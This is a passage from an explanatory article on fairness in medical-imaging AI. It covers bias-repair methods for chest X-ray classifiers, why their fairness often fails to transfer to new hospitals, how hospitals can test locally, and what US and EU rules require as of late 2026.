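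Levelling down is not inevitable, however. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Yang and colleagues, reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed the gaps with little loss of performance, at least on patients from the training hospitals. Sun and colleagues also narrowed the gap, and their average accuracy fell by only about one point. But they report averages rather than results for each group, so some levelling down may have occurred.

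Zietlow and colleagues propose a method to help the worst-off group directly. During training, they repeatedly check which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out images, then use a generative network to blend images from that group that share a label, and add the results to the training data. With groups defined by both sex and label, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%. Average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so at least some other groups lost accuracy. The method also assumes that a blended image keeps its label, which is more plausible for eyeglasses than for a small tumour.

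Several recent methods explicitly require avoiding harm. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) adjusts the groups' weights during training while seeking solutions in which no group could do better without another doing worse. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) train separate features and a separate final layer for each group, and deliberately make the groups easier to tell apart. They use a group's own model only if it does at least as well as a shared model on held-out patients from that group. On eye, skin and X-ray images, they report smaller gaps without harm to any group. This approach suits a disease that looks different in different groups. But because it uses the group openly, it could apply one hospital's disease rates at another, as the group-using classifier does.

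Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, applied a similar standard to existing methods. They carefully tuned ordinary training, then tested whether each method could narrow the accuracy gap without lowering accuracy for either group. Most methods did not reliably beat ordinary training, but one that combined several kinds of image distortion did. Two of the seven image collections were of skin conditions, and none were of chest X-rays.

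These standards depend on how researchers measure harm. At the training hospital in the example, ordinary training produces the group-using classifier, which correctly classifies 90% of patients in group B by calling them all healthy. Resampling lowers that figure to 80%, so it would fail a no-harm test based on accuracy. Yet the classifier trained with resampling finds 80 of the 100 ill patients in group B whom the original classifier missed.

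## Do the repairs hold at a new hospital?

Researchers have tested most repairs on patients from the hospital that supplied the training images, but hospitals often buy software developed elsewhere. Yang and colleagues ran the largest test on patients from other hospitals. Their repaired classifiers generally stayed accurate there but often did not stay fair.

### How the test worked

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. Each network predicted one of four labels: "No Finding", pleural effusion, collapsed lung or enlarged heart. For each label, the researchers compared patients by age, race, sex, and sex and race together, giving 16 combinations of label and attribute. They trained 216 networks per combination, using six training methods, 12 settings of each method and three random starts per setting.

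The methods were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, two kinds of adversarial training (DANN and CDANN), and averaging a network's weights during training. CDANN is a version of DANN that is meant to remove group information only among patients with the same label.

The outside patients came from Stanford's CheXpert dataset in California, two collections from Bethesda, Maryland (one of them the NIH's), PadChest in Spain and VinDr in Vietnam. Only CheXpert includes patients' race, so all the results on race at a new hospital come from Stanford.

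### Encoding and error gaps in Boston

On new patients from Boston, ordinary networks had underdiagnosis gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks whose features encoded the group more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The researchers give correlations for five of the 16 combinations.

| Label | Attribute | Correlation of encoding with gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
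| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations do not prove that the networks relied on the group. The networks differed in settings such as the learning rate, which could affect encoding and gaps separately. For example, a network that learned more detail about the body might encode age better and also respond more to real differences in how disease looks at different ages. The reported p-values imply that each correlation covers only about 25 to 35 networks. Brown and colleagues had a stronger design because they deliberately varied how strongly their networks encoded age.

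### Accuracy transferred better than fairness

The repairs worked in Boston, where the rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest adults and patients over 80. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC, and resampling narrowed the gaps in some cases.

Yang and colleagues tested the same networks on the outside patients. For all 16 combinations, networks with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher one elsewhere. The gaps were much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so a network that was fair in Boston was very likely to be fair elsewhere. For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere.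 The correlation was negative for five combinations and positive but below 0.5 for three more.

Pooling the outside collections may explain part of this inconsistency for age and sex. Collapsed lung appears in 28.4% of images in one Bethesda collection and 0.3% of those in PadChest, while patients over 80 account for 0.9% of the Bethesda images and 22.6% of PadChest's. An age gap in the pooled data could therefore partly reflect differences between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues found a median racial gap in false alarms of 21 points when they pooled hospitals, but only 12 and 6 points within the two hospitals that record race. Pooling can't explain the −0.50, because the only outside patients with recorded race came from Stanford.

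### Splitting the outside gap into parts

To find out where an outside gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into the gap at the training hospital and the change in each group's error rate. If *L*(*g*, *h*) is the error rate of group *g* at hospital *h*, then:

*L*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, new) − *L*(*g*<sub>2</sub>, new) = [*L*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, home) − *L*(*g*<sub>2</sub>, home)] + [*L*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, new) − *L*(*g*<sub>1</sub>, home)] − [*L*(*g*<sub>2</sub>, new) − *L*(*g*<sub>2</sub>, home)]

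They apply this to an ordinary network trained on CheXpert to predict "No Finding" and tested in Boston. At Stanford, its false-positive rate was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, which was not a significant difference. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men. The gap between women and men in Boston is therefore −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points. They report 3.2, and rounding in the parts could just barely account for the discrepancy.

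Nearly all of this gap came from the move. Developers who tested the network only at Stanford would have found no gap to repair, but in Boston it wrongly called ill women healthy more often than it did ill men. The formula shows that the move affected women more, but not why.

A change in disease rates alone would not produce such a result if the threshold stayed the same. In the two-hospital example, the group-using classifier misses the same share of each group's ill patients at both hospitals, so the home gap is 80 points and both changes are zero. Likewise, a repaired classifier with equal error rates would keep them if only the disease rates changed. When fairness does not transfer, something else must also differ, such as the equipment, the severity of disease, the labels or the threshold.

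The choice of threshold may have affected this study's results, because Yang and colleagues report choosing the threshold with the highest F1 score separately for each dataset. The table shows what that rule would do to the group-using classifier.

| Threshold | F1, training hospital | F1, new hospital | Gap in missed cases, either hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 80 points |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | None |

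The rule would select 0.5 at the training hospital and 0.3 at the new one. The gap in missed cases would disappear, although the classifier would still use the group as before. The same rule could create a gap if the disease rates were different.

### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

Developers often have to choose a model before they have any images from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing one using only data from the training hospital. They excluded networks whose AUROC was much lower than that of the best ordinary network. Then, for 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute, they measured how much larger each chosen network's outside gap was than the smallest among the candidates.

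Networks whose features contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, on average, than networks chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. When the researchers took the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital from each training method, the one trained with DANN had the smallest gaps at other hospitals on average.

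The advantage may be small. In an MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes adversarially trained networks as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as GroupDRO. The study's p-values, as small as 10<sup>−117</sup>, are too small to come from two sets of 42 results. Like those reported for CheXzero, they probably reflect the number of resamples. Only eight of the 42 combinations involve race, and all eight are at Stanford.

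A small gap at the home hospital might be a poor guide to the gap elsewhere, for at least two reasons. When developers choose from up to 216 networks, the smallest gap may be partly due to luck. A gap may also be small because two faults cancel out. For example, a network might recognise disease less well in one group but give that group higher scores overall, so that it misses the same share of ill patients in both groups. If either fault changes at the next hospital, the gap returns. A network that can hardly tell the groups apart has less scope for this cancellation.

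In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue against making the least possible encoding a goal in itself. They show that a change in disease rates affects Petersen and colleagues' strict and looser requirements differently. Suppose an unchanged model moves to a hospital with different disease rates, but each group's ill patients look the same on images as before, and so do its healthy patients. Features that matched across groups separately among ill and healthy patients will still match, but features that matched only overall generally will not, because the mix of ill and healthy patients in each group has changed.

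Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of matching on CheXpert after removing half of the women with each disease, which widened the gap in disease rates between men and women.

| Training | Sex from features, edema | Error-rate gap, edema | Sex from features, enlarged heart | Error-rate gap, enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Features matched overall | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
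| Features matched by label | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The columns on sex give the AUROC of the best probe. Edema is fluid in the lung tissue. Both methods narrowed the gaps and lowered the AUROC for disease by only 0.01, but they widened the difference in calibration between men and women. Neither removed all the information about sex. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods did not fully remove group information. They recommend limiting the encoding of this information to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions.

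This advice fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who considered only networks that were still accurate and chose the one that encoded the least group information. Parikh and colleagues tested their X-ray networks only on Stanford patients, so they did not show which method would be fairer at a new hospital. Their proof supports matching features by label, but DANN, which aims to match them overall, did best on average in the earlier study. DANN also tends to leave much of the group information in the features, which may explain why it did less harm than expected from the theory.

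### What each view predicts at a new hospital

If the networks had learned bad features, they should recognise disease less well at a new hospital, especially in the groups with the largest gaps. Overall accuracy fell too little to support this as the main explanation. But an overall measure such as AUROC can hide a decline in a small group, and a rise in false positives for women could come from poorer recognition of disease or from scores that are too high. Poorer recognition would lower the AUROC calculated for women alone.

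The proxy-goal view predicts that a network will keep its ability to recognise disease but make its errors on different patients, which is close to what Yang and colleagues found. It also explains why networks with less group information did better, since a network needs to recognise the group to follow the proxy. But it does not explain why the gaps changed. If a network recognises race equally well at both hospitals and uses it in the same way, each group's error rate should stay the same at a fixed threshold. For the gaps to change, the cue would have to change, perhaps because one hospital images its patients differently.

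If the labels and the patients cause the gaps, the gaps should vary between hospitals in no fixed direction, even for the same network. Correlations as different as 0.98 and −0.50 are consistent with that. Yang and colleagues also found that, for most groups, disease rates and the images themselves differed significantly between hospitals. When they balanced the test patients by age, race and disease prevalence, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained. The remaining gaps could still come from label errors or differences in severity, which balancing does not remove.

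The advantage of networks that encode less demographic information is at most weak evidence against this view. Jones and Glocker showed that label errors in one group do the most harm when a network can tell the groups apart, so a network with less group information would also be less likely to learn one hospital's errors.

Differences between patients can make accuracy appear to fall. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes models that were each tested at one of five hospitals after being developed at the other four. At four of the five test hospitals, the models performed worse than at the development hospitals. At three of those four, the drop shrank or disappeared when the researchers tested only patients who resembled those at the development hospitals. The analysis concerns overall performance, so explaining the gaps would require a similar comparison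 within each racial or age group.

### Newer studies

More recent research confirms that a classifier can still rank patients well at a new hospital when its old threshold no longer works there. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) trained two networks on the NIH collection and tested them elsewhere. For a DenseNet-121, average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings CheXpert shares with the NIH data. On ten findings in the Vietnamese collection, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because several radiologists had agreed on the labels there.

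At the threshold chosen on NIH patients, however, the same network detected 42% of edema cases at the NIH and under 1% at Stanford. Its detection rate for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. AUROC for both conditions stayed above 0.82 at Stanford. The second network's detection rate for collapsed or airless lung tissue (atelectasis) rose from 50% to 70%.

The direction of the change is hard to predict. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that classifiers usually still caught most disease at other hospitals but raised more false alarms. It attributes this mainly to differences between datasets rather than network design.

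Neither study compares groups, but both matter for fairness. If a network misses 99% of edema cases, the gap in miss rates between groups will be close to zero because it misses almost everyone in each group. If a hospital then lowered the threshold to detect more cases, it could reveal a gap that the old threshold had hidden.

The evidence on foundation models is mixed. CheXzero's advantage over a supervised network in Boston generally did not carry over to other hospitals. *FairEnc* (2026), by contrast, reports that the fairness of a vision-language model for detecting glaucoma transferred well to a different type of eye image, although its accuracy did not always transfer. Its outside test covered only age and gender, and the loss of accuracy may have narrowed the gaps between groups.

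Askari and Golnari narrowed age gaps in foundation models by erasing demographic information, but they fitted the erasure on all 15,000 sampled patients, including the test patients. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether the repair would work on patients from another hospital. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes keeping models fair across different data as a fundamental challenge and notes that foundation models lack comprehensive fairness benchmarks.

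Many developers do not test their models at a new hospital or compare results across patient groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that had not supplied training data, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 compared results by the mother's characteristics, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points. None had tested a repair on future patients.

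### Testing on local patients

In Trafton's article, Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the 2024 study, advises hospitals to test any outside model thoroughly on their own patients, and to train models on their own data when they have enough. Mottez and colleagues provide some support for training on local data, since the gaps they measured in Boston narrowed when they fitted a new classifier on images from there.

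A local test needs many patients. If a classifier misses about 20% of ill patients in each of two groups, a hospital needs about 490 ill patients from each group to measure the gap in miss rates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means nearly 5,000 patients per group. With 100 ill patients per group, the margin is about 11 points, too wide to detect a gap like the one between men and women in Boston.

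Small hospitals may have to pool results with similar hospitals or collect them for several years. They can check overall detection and false-alarm rates much sooner, and that would catch a failure as large as the one with edema. A threshold can be wrong for everyone at a new site, so it makes sense to correct it before judging the gaps between groups.

Yang and colleagues also recommend continuously monitoring patients' outcomes and the model's performance, both overall and for each group, after a hospital starts using the model. Their formula would help with this, but a hospital can apply it only if the developer discloses each group's error rates at the training hospital.

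### What US and EU rules require at the end of 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FDA did not require tests on outside patients and relied on the developer's own assessment. By May of that year, the agency had approved 882 AI-enabled devices, 671 of them for radiology.

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says its recommendations cover a device's whole life, from design to maintenance. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, writes in *AI as health care* that the FDA encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias and monitor devices after release. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026).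 An FDA agenda lists the final version on its lower-priority "B-list".

Under the FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer can describe in advance how it will modify an AI device and assess the changes. In principle, such a plan might cover recalibration for new hospitals. But FDA guidance cannot require a developer to test by group or by site, because it does not create "legally enforceable responsibilities", as Knobbe Martens quotes the agency.

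The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will be more explicit, requiring developers of high-risk systems to use data that represent the people the system is meant for and reflect the place where it will be used. As adopted, the act applies these duties to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay. The EU's existing Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

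US hospitals that receive federal money have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these range from AI software to paper flowcharts. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* says hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, with compliance due by 1 May 2025. This does not explicitly require hospitals to measure error rates by group on local patients.

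The provision on these tools, Section 92.210, is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination by race, age and disability, and against other aspects of sex discrimination.

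It is less clear how HHS would treat an unintended racial gap. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means unequal effects without intent to discriminate, which is how a biased classifier would usually cause harm. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, the change took effect immediately. The change does not repeal Section 92.210, but it may make HHS less likely to act on an unintended racial gap.

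Hospitals may also receive less information from developers. ONC, the HHS office that certifies health-record software, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove the requirement for "model cards", which are standard descriptions of AI tools. HHS has since finalized that change, according to Yesil's *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (2026). Yesil reports that Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, has promised to keep providing such documentation voluntarily, but smaller developers have no obligation to do so. Without a developer's figures for each group, a hospital can still measure the gap between groups among its own patients, but it cannot tell whether that gap existed before the tool was moved there.
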